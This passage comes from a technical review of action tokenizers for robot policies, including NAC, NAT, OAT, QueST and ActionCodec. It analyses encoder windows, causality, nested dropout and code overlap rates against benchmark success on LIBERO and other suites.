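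They say that cutting the actions into patches works better than feeding them directly to a transformer, but they publish no ablation of the patching. Their ablation of the tokenizer's network compares three kinds of layers:

| Network | Reconstruction error | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutions only | 0.0027 | 96.2% |
| Transformer only | 0.0036 | 95.3% |
| Both (FASTer) | 0.0021 | 97.9% |

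On LIBERO the standard encoder reduces the chunk to a single position in time. If the convolutional version does the same, its codes also cover all 20 steps. In that case the table compares ways of combining the steps, and its first row does not measure the effect of a narrower window, even though convolutions look more local than attention.

The success rate also depended on the number of residual codebooks. It rose from 93.4% with one to 97.9% with three, then fell to 96.6% with eight. More codebooks allow finer reconstruction but give the policy more codes to predict.

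### Coarse-to-Control: two patches and two time scales

*Coarse-to-Control* (2026) describes a policy that first predicts a rough plan for the next 160 steps and then the 20 steps it will carry out. The same tokenizer encodes both, with an extra input to indicate which one it is encoding. To fit the plan into 20 steps, the system adds up the motion in each group of eight steps. For the gripper, it keeps only the last value in each group, so if the gripper closes at step 3 and reopens at step 6, the plan omits the closure.

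Coarse-to-Control encodes the plan and the actions for execution separately, each with two temporal patches, seven action dimensions and three codebooks, for 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 codes each. This is twice as many as FASTer uses for a LIBERO chunk of the same length, because FASTer has only one position in time.

| System and use | Steps | Positions in time | Codes | Nominal window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
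| FASTer, one arm (LIBERO) | 20 | 1 | 21 | 20 steps |
| FASTer, two arms | 32 | 2 | 84 | 16 steps |
| FASTer, whole body | 32 | 2 | 126 | 16 steps |
| Coarse-to-Control, execution | 20 | 2 | 42 | 10 steps |
| Coarse-to-Control, plan | 160 | 2 | 42 | 80 steps |

The true window matches the nominal ten steps only if the encoder keeps the two patches separate. The published design puts a patching step before a residual-quantizing autoencoder but doesn't specify whether later layers mix the patches. Mixing seems likely because the system closely resembles FASTer, even in its codebook size and simulation training mixture. One could settle this by changing only action 20 in a few chunks and checking whether the latents for the first patch change.

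The robot's decoder never receives the codes in the plan, so changing one can affect the movement only by leading the policy to choose different codes for execution. Planning and execution share a codebook, but a code nominally stands for 10 steps in one use and 80 in the other, and the decoder also takes the extra input into account. Each code therefore needs a separate interpretation for each use. In practice the two uses favour different codes. The overlap between their frequency distributions was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical use.

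Planning raised average success on LIBERO from 96.45% to 97.90% with the same tokenizer. A plan covering only 40 steps gave 97.55%. The evidence is less clear on whether two temporal patches are better than one. *Coarse-to-Control* lists a baseline without a plan or a shared tokenizer, which reached 95.40%, about one point less than the shared tokenizer without a plan. The baseline's scores on all four LIBERO suites are identical to those Liu and colleagues give for FASTer without block-wise prediction, so they are probably from the same runs, with 21 codes per chunk. The shared tokenizer's advantage could come from the shorter nominal window, from twice as many bits, from training the tokenizer on plans as well, or from chance.

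### When patching keeps a code local

A single attention layer can undo the division into patches. Suppose a chunk has two patches, summarized by the numbers 4 and 0. The layer replaces each number with three quarters of itself plus a quarter of the other, which gives 3 and 1. If the movement in the second patch changes and its number becomes 4, the layer outputs 4 and 4. The first latent has changed from 3 to 4, although the first patch did not change. In a decoder, the same layer would spread a change in the second code to the actions in the first patch.

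A code therefore keeps the window of its patch only if no later encoder layer mixes patches from different times, and its span stays within the patch only if no decoder layer does so either. This rule applies to attention, normalization over time, and convolutions that reach a neighbouring patch.

Mixing within a block of time is harmless. In FASTer's two-arm setting, a mask could let each patch attend to all 14 action dimensions, but only within its own half of the chunk. The encoder could still use the fact that a hand usually slows down before its gripper closes, as long as both happen in the same half. If the decoder used the same mask and no convolution crossed the boundary between the halves, each code would have a window and a span of at most 16 steps.

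This would add few bits, since one boundary in the middle of a 32-step chunk adds about 4% in the earlier chain of correlated steps. A more practical problem is that the decoder would produce steps 16 and 17 from separate codes. Their errors might not match, so the decoded movement could jump at the boundary. Letting only the decoder mix patches could smooth the jump while keeping the encoder windows short, but each code could then affect the whole chunk again.

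## NAC: a convolutional encoder taken from audio coding

*NAC* (Jawaid and Xiang, 2026) takes its encoder from neural audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound into codes. The encoder is made entirely of convolutions, which seems a natural way to keep codes local. Whether the codes are local depends on how far the convolutions reach compared with the length of a chunk, which is very short by audio standards. The tokenizer, called the Neural Action Codec (NAC), is not causal.

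### Flattening the chunk

An audio encoder takes one long row of numbers, called samples. NAC turns a chunk of 32 steps and seven dimensions into a row of 224 samples by listing the seven numbers of step 1, then the seven of step 2, and so on. In *NAT*, Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang (2026) use the same order in a successor to NAC and call it time-major.

The order of the samples determines whether a short convolution is local in time. In time-major order, 28 neighbouring samples are four complete steps. If NAC instead wrote out all 32 values of the first dimension before starting the second, the first 28 samples would be steps 1 to 28 of the first dimension. The next 28 would be steps 29 to 32 of that dimension and steps 1 to 24 of the second. Causal padding would then make the encoder causal along the signal but not in time, because the second latent would already depend on step 32.

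Time-major order has a drawback too, since neighbouring samples measure different things. If the hand moves steadily to the right with the gripper open, the signal might be 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, repeated at each time step, so a smooth movement becomes a signal that jumps up and down. A convolution also applies the same weights at every position, so a weight that multiplies a sideways movement at one position multiplies a rotation at another.

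The total downsampling factor therefore determines where in a step each latent starts. With a factor of 28, every latent starts at the first dimension of a step, but with a factor of 32, the second latent would start at sample 33, which is the fifth dimension of step 5.

The flattened signal is sensitive to position, because shifting it by one sample turns a movement along one axis into a movement along another. Jawaid and Xiang showed this sensitivity by training NAC with a loss that compares the strength of each frequency but ignores its phase, which determines where the peaks fall. The policy trained on these codes never succeeded. Adding a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell decoded signals from real ones, raised success to 48%.

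### How far the convolutions reach

NAC's encoder follows SEANet, a design from audio processing that stacks ordinary and strided convolutions. The published settings don't include kernel sizes, strides or dilations (gaps between the inputs of a convolution), so the encoder's window can only be estimated.

The number of codes limits the possible strides. NAC produces 12 codes per chunk in two quantization stages, and the number of codes in each stage must divide 224 evenly. Only 4 and 8 meet this condition and add up to 12. The first stage therefore produces four codes that nominally represent eight steps each, and the second produces eight codes that represent four steps each. The standard version of NAT also has eight latents, and its encoder has strides of 4 and 7, which multiply to give the factor of 28.

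For the kernels, the best guide is EnCodec, an audio codec with the same type of encoder. Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022), in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, describe a first convolution with kernel size 7, two convolutions with kernel size 3 before each downsampling layer, downsampling kernels twice as long as their strides, and a last convolution with kernel size 7. With strides of 4 and 7, and no dilation, this gives

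$$R = 1 + 6 + 4 + 7 + (4 \times 4) + (13 \times 4) + (6 \times 28) = 254 \text{ samples}$$

Dividing by seven gives about 36 time steps, which is longer than the chunk. If the encoder splits its padding between the two ends, as non-causal EnCodec does, the windows are as follows.

| Latent | Nominal window | Estimated window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 1–20 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 1–24 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 1–28 |
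| 4 | 13–16 | 1–32 |
| 5 | 17–20 | 1–32 |
| 6 | 21–24 | 4–32 |
| 7 | 25–28 | 8–32 |
| 8 | 29–32 | 12–32 |

NAC pads with mirrored copies of the values near the edge. These values are already inside the windows, so the mirroring doesn't widen the windows.

EnCodec's own strides are 2, 4, 5 and 8. By the same calculation, its convolutions have a window of 2,820 samples, or 0.12 seconds of sound at 24,000 samples a second. Both windows are about nine latents wide. Nine latents are a small part of a recording that lasts several seconds, but a 32-step chunk has only eight latents.

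The last convolution accounts for 168 of the 254 samples. Reducing its kernel size to 1 would shrink the window to 86 samples, or about 12 steps, and make the encoder usefully local. Jawaid and Xiang didn't test this or any other change to the encoder.

It is also unclear whether NAC's encoder contains a recurrent layer. EnCodec's last convolution directly follows a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a running summary from one latent to the next. Jawaid and Xiang call NAC's encoder fully convolutional, but NAT's encoder has an LSTM that Jawaid and colleagues don't list among their three changes to NAC. If NAC's encoder has an LSTM that runs forwards, the windows of latents 6 to 8 also extend back to step 1.

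NAC's encoder uses weight normalization, which rescales the network's weights rather than the signal, so it can't leak later actions the way VQ-VLA's group normalization might.

### Codes of two widths

NAC's quantizer comes from another audio codec, SNAC (Siuzdak, 2024), which ext, ends residual quantization so that each stage can work at its own time resolution. The package description on PyPI, *Multi-Scale Neural Audio Codec*, gives one reason for this. With about ten coarse codes a second, a language model that can process 2,048 tokens at once can capture the structure of about three minutes of music.

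Each stage averages groups of neighbouring latents, quantizes the averages, copies the result back to every latent in the group and subtracts it:

$$c^i = \arg\min_j \lVert \mathrm{pool}_i(r^{i-1}) - e^i_j \rVert_2, \qquad r^i = r^{i-1} - \mathrm{repeat}_i\big(e^i_{c^i}\big)$$

Suppose four latents are the single numbers 3, 5, 8 and 10, and both codebooks contain every integer. The first stage averages the latents in pairs and codes the averages, 4 and 9. Subtracting these leaves −1, 1, −1 and 1, which the second stage codes one by one.

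A fine code has the same encoder window as its coarse code, because it depends on everything that affects the coarse code. Suppose a change in the movement raises the second latent from 5 to 7 while the first stays at 3. The first average rises to 5, and the pair's remainders become −2 and 2, so the first latent's fine code changes from −1 to −2. In NAC, each code's window covers at least eight steps, even if the latents' windows don't overlap. With the estimated windows above, every code depends on at least 24 steps.

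A coarse code affects more latents than a fine code. Replacing the coarse code 4 with 6 raises the first two latents by 2, whereas replacing the first fine code changes only the first latent.

The decoder makes this difference less clear. It contains convolutions and attention layers, and Jawaid and Xiang don't describe a mask, so every code can probably affect the whole chunk. Its output layer predicts the strength and phase of each frequency and converts them back into a signal with an inverse Fourier transform. This transform adds up short frames that normally overlap.

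If the gripper closes too early at step 9, the codes to check first are the second coarse code, for steps 9 to 16, and the third fine code, for steps 9 to 12. The fine code records only how its latent differs from the average of the pair. In the example, a fine code of 1 gives a latent of 5 when the coarse code is 4 and 10 when the coarse code is 9. Snippets with the same fine code will therefore contain a mixture of movements, so it helps to sort them by coarse code first.

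The policy predicts all the coarse codes before any of the fine ones, so it has already determined the rough movement for steps 25 to 32 when it predicts the fine code for steps 1 to 4.

Jawaid and colleagues varied the widths in NAT, which keeps NAC's pooled stages but replaces the learned codebooks with finite scalar quantization. The table shows how many steps each code nominally covers at each stage. Every stage has 512 possible codes. "Success" is measured on LIBERO-10, which they call LIBERO-Long.

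| Steps per code, by stage | Codes per chunk | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 4, 4 | 28 | 76.6% |
| 16, 8, 8, 8 | 14 | 73.3% |
| 16, 8, 4 | 14 | 65.1% |
| 32, 16, 8, 4 | 15 | 61.1% |
| 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 | 31 | 70.2% |
| 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 63 | 67.6% |

Codes of similar width worked better than codes of widely varying width. The second and fourth rows both have four stages and almost the same number of bits, but their success rates differ by 12 points. A single code for the whole chunk may be a poor use of bits because an average over 32 steps leaves most of the movement to the finer stages, and even 63 codes didn't make up for this.

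### NAC's results

Jawaid and Xiang gave the three learned tokenizers the same number of bits and trained the same small transformer policy on each tokenizer's codes. To reach that number of bits, VQ-VLA needed 12 codes per chunk, three times as many as in its original form.

| Method | Codes per chunk | Bits | LIBERO-10 | RoboMimic | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC | 12 | 120 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 50.0% |
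| OAT | 12 | 120 | 44.2% | 31.9% | 40.0% |
| FAST | 36 | 360 | 38.0% | 28.4% | 40.0% |
| VQ-VLA | 12 | 120 | 10.9% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| Binning | 224 | 2,240 | 4.0% | 7.6% | 6.3% |

NAC's lead over OAT on LIBERO-10 is several times the reported error of about one point. On RoboMimic, another collection of simulated tasks, the errors are about as large as the gap. The real robot made ten attempts at each of eight tasks with each method, so NAC succeeded in 40 of 80 attempts and OAT in 32.

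NAC's mean squared reconstruction error on 14,000 held-out chunks was 0.0008. A loss computed on frequencies, together with a discriminator, reduced it to 0.0002, but success stayed about the same (48.3%, against 49.2%). Jawaid and Xiang don't give the baselines' errors on this test. With a loss borrowed from audio that compares the logarithm of the energy in frequency bands spaced to match human hearing, the policy succeeded in 0% of trials. Without the logarithm, success was 44.6%, so the likely cause of the failures is the weight the logarithm gives to faint frequencies.

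The ablations cover the loss, the discriminator and the output layer, but not the encoder, so they don't show whether NAC's convolutions account for its lead. The lead also isn't evidence for or against making the encoder causal.

The lead also disappeared in a later test. Jawaid and colleagues retrained the tokenizers on a large collection of movements that excluded the robots used for evaluation, with 28 codes per chunk for each learned tokenizer. Averaged over four benchmarks, NAC succeeded in 29.0% of trials, OAT in 36.6%, ActionCodec in 40.9%, FAST in 43.4% and NAT in 47.0%. With tokenizers trained only on human hand movements, NAC's success on LIBERO-10 fell from 57.8% to 25.1%, while NAT's fell from 77.9% to 74.4%. NAC seems to depend heavily on training data that resembles the movements it encodes. Its learned codebooks may be part of the reason, because putting residual vector quantization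 back into an early version of NAT reduced performance by 8.8 points.

### Making the encoder causal

Unlike NAC, NAT is causal. Its encoder pads only at the start and its LSTM runs forwards, so no latent depends on later actions. The pooled stage makes the codes slightly less causal. It averages latents 1 and 2, so the first coarse code and the fine codes of latent 1 depend on steps 5 to 8. Jawaid and colleagues note that the coarse code can depend on up to four future steps. An earlier version avoided this by delaying the coarse code until the encoder had processed both latents.

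A non-causal NAT succeeded in 77.5% of trials on LIBERO-10, compared with 75.8% for the causal version. Each figure has a 95% interval of more than three points, so the true effect of causality could be anywhere from a loss of about six points to a gain of about three. In QueST, by contrast, making both the encoder and decoder causal raised success on LIBERO-90 by ten points. The NAT comparison also changed the encoder and decoder together, and reconstruction errors are not reported for it.

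A causal decoder lets the robot start moving before the whole chunk is ready. In a version of NAT with eight steps per latent, the first four codes decode to eight actions, which were ready after 19 milliseconds, compared with 40 milliseconds for the whole chunk.

Unlike most encoders, NAT's causal encoder is also used on the robot. While the robot finishes its current chunk, NAT encodes the remaining actions as the start of the next chunk and fills the rest with copies of the last action. The policy keeps the codes for the real actions and predicts the others. Because the encoder is causal, the copies can't change the codes before them, except where pooling combines real actions with copies. This method roughly halved the jump between the last action of one chunk and the first of the next, from 0.126 to 0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1.

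### What audio codecs lose

Audio researchers have made similar comparisons because live calls can't wait for later sound. EnCodec has causal and non-causal versions. The causal version puts all its padding before the first sample and can output 13 milliseconds of sound as soon as it has received that much. The non-causal version splits the padding between the two ends. It also cuts the sound into one-second pieces, rescales each piece and normalizes over time, none of which suits live use. Because of these other differences, comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of looking ahead.

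*Scaling Transformers for Low-Bitrate High-Quality Speech Coding* (2024) provides a closer comparison. The researchers took a trained non-causal speech codec, limited its attention to the past, replaced its convolutions with causal ones and trained it for another 200,000 steps. At the same 700 bits per second, two of the six quality scores didn't change to two decimal places, one worsened by less than 1%, and the other three worsened by 4%, 9% and 15%. The paper calls the causal version marginally worse. Because the causal version started from a non-causal model, the result doesn't show how well a codec trained causally from the beginning would do.

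Other codecs have lost more quality when made causal. *A Streamable Neural Audio Codec with Residual Scalar-Vector Quantization for Real-Time Communication* (2025) reports a significant loss when MDCTCodec, an existing codec, was simply made fully causal. The paper's own causal codec, which has a redesigned quantizer, performed about as well as the non-causal MDCTCodec at the same bitrate. Much of the loss may therefore come from using a design tuned for non-causal coding.

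*APCodec* (2024) also describes worse sound in its low-latency version, and trains that version to imitate the non-causal one to recover some of the quality. But the low-latency version replaces most convolutions with layers that process each position separately, so it loses past context as well as future context. *AudioCodex* (2026), which presents a causal codec with continuous latents, acknowledges that non-causal decoding can still give better quality.

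These results suggest that causality reduces reconstruction quality somewhat and that careful design can recover much of the loss. They are only a rough guide to action tokenizers, because live audio needs both a causal encoder and a causal decoder, and none of these comparisons measures their effects separately. An action tokenizer can pair a causal encoder with a decoder that uses every code, as QueST does, which may recover some of what the encoder loses.

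NAC also uses far more bits per value than EnCodec does at its lowest setting. EnCodec uses 1,500 bits for 24,000 samples, or 0.06 bits per sample, while NAC uses 0.54 bits per number. Audio scores measure how a recording sounds. They don't measure how easily a policy can predict the codes, or small errors that may make a robot fail, such as placing its hand a few millimetres too high.

Chunks are also so short that their edges matter much more. In a long recording, a causal codec can use plenty of past sound to compute almost every latent. In a 32-step action chunk with eight latents, a causal encoder computes the first latent from only four actions, with no past to use, and the robot carries out those four actions first.

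## OAT and ActionCodec: causal masks between codes that each see the whole chunk

A causal encoder has to compute the first code from only the first few actions. In OAT and ActionCodec, every code can depend on every action in the chunk. OAT has a causal mask and ActionCodec tested one, but these masks only restrict how the codes depend on one another.

OAT is causal in a different sense from QueST, which is causal in time. OAT is causal in code order, so when its encoder computes code 3, it can use its results for codes 1 and 2 but not those for code 4. OAT's codes have no positions in time. If code 1 stood for the start of the chunk and code 8 for the end, the two senses would coincide. The policies of VQ-BeT and STAR are also causal in code order.

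### OAT's registers

OAT encodes 32 actions as eight codes. Its encoder is a transformer that takes the 32 actions and eight learned vectors called registers. Attention layers move information from the actions into the registers. The encoder then discards the action vectors and rounds each register to a code, using the same FSQ levels as QueST.

The actions attend to one another but not to the registers, while every register attends to all 32 actions. A causal mask applies among the eight registers, so register 5 attends to registers 1 to 5 but not to registers 6 to 8. This mask doesn't narrow any code's encoder window, which is still 32 steps because each register attends to every action directly.

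Each code also has a span of 32 steps, because every time step in the decoder attends to all the codes, as in QueST.

The mask alone doesn't determine what any code describes. The first register could encode the hand's average direction, the gripper's final position or something else. OAT orders the codes from coarse to fine with a training method called nested dropout.

### Why the first code describes the whole chunk

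At each training step, nested dropout keeps only the first $K$ codes, with $K$ chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a learned placeholder. The decoder still has to reconstruct all 32 actions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, an extended study of OAT, choose $K$ from the powers of two with equal probability, which for eight codes means 1, 2, 4 or 8. If $\varepsilon(K)$ is the error with $K$ codes, the average error in training is

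$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(K)] = \varepsilon(0) - \sum_{i=1}^{8} P(K \ge i)\,\big(\varepsilon(i-1) - \varepsilon(i)\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the error that code $i$ removes, and $P(K \ge i)$ is the chance that dropout keeps code $i$. Dropout always keeps the first code, keeps the second three quarters of the time, the third and fourth half the time, and the last four a quarter of the time. Removing a given amount of error with the first code therefore counts four times as much as removing it with the eighth.

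Suppose a chunk contains only the hand's speed at each of eight steps, and the hand slows down as it approaches a cup: 9, 7, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2. The first code gives the average speed, 5. The second gives how far the first half's average is above the overall average. Codes 3 and 4 do the same for the pairs within each half, and codes 5 to 8 for the single steps within each pair.

| Codes kept | Decoded chunk | Mean squared error |
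|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8, 8, 6, 6, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 9, 7, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2 | 0 |

The average error over the four cases is about 1.9. If each code instead gave the speed at one step, and the decoder filled in missing steps by repeating the last speed it had, the errors would be 21.5, 9, 5.25 and 0, for an average of 8.9. A trained decoder would fill in the missing steps more accurately, but it would still have to guess them. Nested dropout thus pushes the encoder away from codes in time order, because the early codes have to describe the end of the chunk as well as the beginning.

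Changing the last speed from 2 to 10 raises the average to 6, so the first code changes. In QueST the first code could not change, because it depends only on the first few steps. Similarly, in the swap test, replacing the first code, 5, with 7 raises all eight decoded speeds by 2.

The later codes in this example happen to be local. The fifth depends on and affects only steps 1 and 2. OAT's training allows such codes but doesn't require them, and its decoder lets any code affect any step. A later code could instead describe a slight wobble throughout the chunk.

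OAT's later codes also differ from those of residual quantization, where each stage receives the exact error left by the stage before it. OAT rounds all its registers at the end, so a later register never receives the rounding error of an earlier one.

Suppose the gripper closes at step 9 when it should have closed at step 12. OAT has no code specific to steps 9 to 12, so someone inspecting the prediction could decode the first code alone, then the first two, the first four and all eight. If the gripper closes at step 12 in the first three versions and at step 9 only in the last, codes 5 to 8 caused the early closure. This shows how late in the prediction the mistake arose, though it may not single out one code.

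Real-robot trials suggest that OAT's early codes describe the whole movement. According to *OAT*, when the robot decoded fewer than four codes, it often nearly succeeded but failed at the last precise step, such as getting a ball all the way into a cup.

### OAT compared with QueST

The OAT paper compares QueST and OAT using the same chunk length, number of codes, FSQ levels, decoder and policy network. They differ mainly in the encoder and nested dropout, so this is one of the closest comparisons between codes with and without an order in time. The table shows success rates in percent. The LIBERO results are for the ten long tasks, and the times are for one prediction on these tasks.

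| Tokenizer | Codes decoded | Time | LIBERO | RoboMimic | MetaWorld | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueST | 8 | 27.1 ms | 48.2 | 66.9 | 17.9 | 52.3 |
| OAT | 8 | 27.4 ms | 56.3 | 73.1 | 24.4 | 54.6 |
| OAT | 4 | 17.4 ms | 46.4 | 65.3 | 19.5 | 51.7 |
| OAT | 2 | 13.2 ms | 39.8 | 52.5 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| OAT | 1 | 10.5 ms | 11.7 | 50.8 | 11.3 | 47.7 |
| OAT without nested dropout | 8 | 27.4 ms | 35.2 | 61.1 | 17.6 | 48.5 |

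With all eight codes, OAT leads QueST by eight points on LIBERO, about seven times the standard error of the difference. Its lead on RoboCasa is about as large as the standard error, so it could be due to chance. On a real robot, OAT succeeded in 32 of 40 trials across two tasks and QueST in 19.

Results for QueST and OAT vary a lot between studies. On the same ten LIBERO tasks, Li and colleagues measured 69.1% for QueST, well above OAT's 56.3% here, while Jawaid and Xiang measured 44.2% for OAT with 12 codes. The policies and training differed, so these figures don't reverse the ranking, but they show that the set-up can matter more than the choice between the two tokenizers. OAT's developers also had the robot execute 16 actions from each chunk, twice as many as in QueST's original tests, which makes the later part of the chunk more important.

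The version of OAT without nested dropout shows the effect of losing time order more clearly. It keeps the registers and the causal mask, but its codes are ordered neither by time nor from coarse to fine. On LIBERO, it scored 13 points below QueST and 21 points below the full OAT. Four ordered codes also outperformed eight unordered ones on all four benchmarks.

QueST's codes are ordered in time, although *OAT* describes them as lacking an order. The result on LIBERO suggests that this order helps the policy, and that removing it hurts the policy unless another order replaces it. The encoders also differ, so some of QueST's lead over the unordered version may come from its convolutions. The unordered version also had a causal mask between registers, so such a mask is clearly not enough by itself.

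OAT can stop after a few codes and still produce a whole chunk, which saves time but makes the movement rougher. A tokenizer with a causal decoder, such as NAT, can also stop early, but it produces only the beginning of the chunk, in its final form. That could be enough for a robot that executes only half of each chunk. QueST cannot stop early in either way, because its decoder needs all eight codes and its training never leaves any out.

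Success on LIBERO also depended on the number of possible values per code, rising from 29.2% with 240 values to 56.3% with 1,000, then falling to 46.9% with 4,375. OAT's developers think the largest set made the codes harder to predict even though it allowed finer reconstruction. Liu and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell smoothly as they decoded more of OAT's codes, but error alone is a poor guide to success, since binning reconstructs actions almost perfectly and reached only 14.4% on LIBERO.

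OAT's advantage may also depend on how the policy uses the codes. Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict the codes while a separate network learned to produce the continuous actions. Only the second network generated the robot's movements. The researchers expected OAT to help because its first code summarizes the whole chunk, so the model has to learn something like a plan. QueST's first code covers the beginning of the chunk. With PaliGemma2 as the vision-language model, average success was 59.0% with OAT and 59.4% with QueST, so OAT's first code gave no measurable advantage in this test.

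### ActionCodec: three ways to connect the codes

In *ActionCodec*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether codes should be able to depend on one another at all. Their tokenizer encodes a chunk of 20 actions, or one second of movement in LIBERO, as 16 codes from a codebook of 2,048 entries. Each chunk therefore takes 176 bits, or 8.8 per step.

The encoder starts with 16 learned vectors, called queries, which play the same role as OAT's registers. Each query takes a weighted sum over the whole chunk. Dong and colleagues compared three versions:

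- In the independent version, the queries attend only to the actions.
- In the self-attention version, every query also attends to every other query.
- In the causal version, each query also attends to the queries before it.

Every code in all three has an encoder window of 20 steps, so the test changes the connections between codes without changing which actions each code can depend on.

Dong and colleagues trained the same small vision-language model as a policy on the codes from each version and tested it on LIBERO-Goal. The policy using independent codes learned faster at first and reached a higher success rate than the policies using the other two versions. In this experiment, a causal mask between codes worked worse than no attention between them.

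To explain this, Dong and colleagues divide the information that helps a policy predict a code into two parts:

$$I(c_k; V, L, c_{<k}) = I(c_k; V, L) + I(c_k; c_{<k} \mid V, L)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. The first part comes from the camera images $V$ and the instruction $L$. The second, which Dong and colleagues call residual grammar, is what the earlier codes add. In training, the policy receives the correct earlier codes, but on the robot it receives its own predictions, which may be wrong. If it relies heavily on them, one mistake can lead to several. Dong and colleagues didn't estimate either part directly.

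They tested the explanation by scrambling one code while the policy was predicting a sequence, then letting the policy predict the rest. They decoded the sequence and measured how far the resulting actions were from the demonstrated ones. The error was lower with independent codes, and it stayed stable wherever the scrambled code was placed.

This result fits the explanation, but the error could come from two sources. A wrong code changes the decoded actions directly, and it can also lead the policy to choose worse codes afterwards. The independent version might do better only because each of its codes affects the decoder less. Scrambling a code after the policy has finished the sequence would measure the direct effect alone. Subtracting that from the total error would show how much the policy's later mistakes add.

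ActionCodec also works well when the policy can't use earlier codes. On all of LIBERO, a larger policy succeeded in 95.5% of trials when it predicted the 16 codes one by one and 95.6% when it predicted them all at once. The second version added a network with 300 million parameters, which may have offset some loss in success rate.

Dong and colleagues point out that "independent" describes the network's connections, not the statistics of the codes. Two queries that never exchange information could both encode the hand's average speed, since both see the same actions. Either code would then determine the other.

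### How this fits with QueST

ActionCodec did best without attention between codes, whereas QueST did better with a causal encoder than with a non-causal one. These findings are compatible because Mete and colleagues never tested QueST without attention between latents, which might have worked better than the causal encoder.

The experiments also differed in what they changed. Removing QueST's causal mask let every latent use all the others and widened the first code's window from four steps to 32, whereas ActionCodec's windows stayed the same in every version. The table assumes the smaller padding for QueST.

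| Encoder | A code's latent can use | Window of first code | Window of last code |
|---|---|---|---|
| QueST | Earlier latents | 1–4 | 1–32 |
| QueST, non-causal | All latents | 1–32 | 1–32 |
| OAT | Earlier latents | 1–32 | 1–32 |
| ActionCodec, causal | Earlier latents | 1–20 | 1–20 |
| ActionCodec, self-attention | All latents | 1–20 | 1–20 |
| ActionCodec, independent | No other latents | 1–20 | 1–20 |
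| Separate blocks of four steps | No other latents | 1–4 | 29–32 |

QueST's gain from causality could therefore come from the shorter windows, fewer connections between the latents, or both. If it came mostly from shorter windows, ActionCodec's result is mostly irrelevant to it. If it came from fewer connections, removing all of QueST's attention layers might help further, and would also make the encoder local.

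The last two rows show how independence differs from locality. ActionCodec's independent codes don't use one another's latents, but a change at step 20 can still alter all 16 codes. Codes can also be local without being independent, for example when each latent attends only to its immediate neighbour through a single layer.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of OAT that divides the registers into groups of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 and blocks attention between registers in the same group. The policy can then predict each group at once, which takes five steps instead of 16. With PaliGemma2, average success was 63.8% for this version and 63.7% for the original. With Qwen3VL, another vision-language model, it fell from 56.8% to 50.6%. This drop may come from predicting several codes at once rather than from the mask, since both changed together. The two versions had similar reconstruction errors, so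 the encoder seems to work about as well without the blocked connections.

### Overlap rate

Dong and colleagues also argue that codes should change little from one moment to the next. Two chunks that start one step apart share 19 of their 20 actions, and the camera images at the two starting points look nearly the same. If most of the codes differ anyway, the policy has to learn different answers for almost identical inputs. The overlap rate measures how many codes stay the same:

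$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{m_t}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of codes per chunk, and $m_t$ is the number that match, position by position, between the chunks starting at steps $t$ and $t+1$. The formula averages the fraction of matching codes over $T$ such pairs. If 4 of 16 codes change, the overlap rate is 75%. Dong and colleagues measured this rate for several tokenizers and trained the same 2.2-billion-parameter model on each.

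| Tokenizer | Steps per chunk | Codes per chunk | Overlap rate | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionCodec | 20 | 16 | 72% | 95.5% |
| VQ-VLA | 5 | 4 | 45% | 60.5% |
| MiniVLA | 8 | 7 | 40% | 82.6% |
| Binning | 20 | 140 | 39% | 3.5% |
| Binning | 8 | 56 | 38% | 53.4% |
| FAST | 20 | 24 on average | 19% | 90.6% |

Overlap rate alone doesn't predict how well a policy will do with a given tokenizer. ActionCodec has the highest overlap rate and the highest success rate, but FAST has the lowest overlap rate and the second-highest success rate.

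FAST's low figure is partly due to how it merges tokens. A small change in one coefficient can change which values merge, which shifts every later token to a new position. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *X-Tokenizer*, observed this when they added slight random noise to actions and counted the edits needed to turn the old code sequence into the new one. When the noise doubled, edits per code rose from 0.31 to 1.45 for FAST but only from 0.31 to 0.53 for their own tokenizer, which always produces the same number of codes.

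A more controlled experiment supports raising the overlap rate within one design. Dong and colleagues trained three versions of their tokenizer with the same number of codes and the same codebook size, varying the strength of an extra loss that pulled the latents for a chunk towards those for a slightly noisy copy.

| Overlap rate | Reconstruction error | Success on LIBERO-Goal after 500 training steps |
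|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.020 | 8.2% |
| 40% | 0.029 | 12.4% |
| 70% | 0.028 | 33.4% |

Success rose by 21 points as overlap increased from 40% to 70%, while reconstruction error barely changed. The policies trained on high-overlap codes also did better at the end of training. All three tokenizers used every codebook entry, so the higher overlap didn't come from the encoder using only a few codes. The code frequencies became somewhat less even, which lowered the maximum possible information in a chunk by about 10 of 176 bits and may have made the codes slightly easier to predict.

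ActionCodec reaches 72% overlap partly because its training directly encourages it. One loss pulls together the latents of neighbouring chunks, and another pulls each chunk's latents towards its language instruction. Residual quantization tends to reduce overlap below 20%, so Dong and colleagues first train a single codebook, then freeze it together with the encoder and add further codebooks for detail. The second stage reduced reconstruction error but raised success on LIBERO only from 95.2% to 95.5%.

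Whether local codes stay the same when the chunk shifts depends on the movement. In the earlier example of the slowing hand, the speeds are 9, 7, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 2. If each of four codes averages two steps, the codes are 8, 6, 4 and 2. If the hand then stops and the chunk moves forward by one step, the averages become 6.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 1. Rounded up to whole numbers, these are 7, 6, 3 and 1, so only the second code stays the same.

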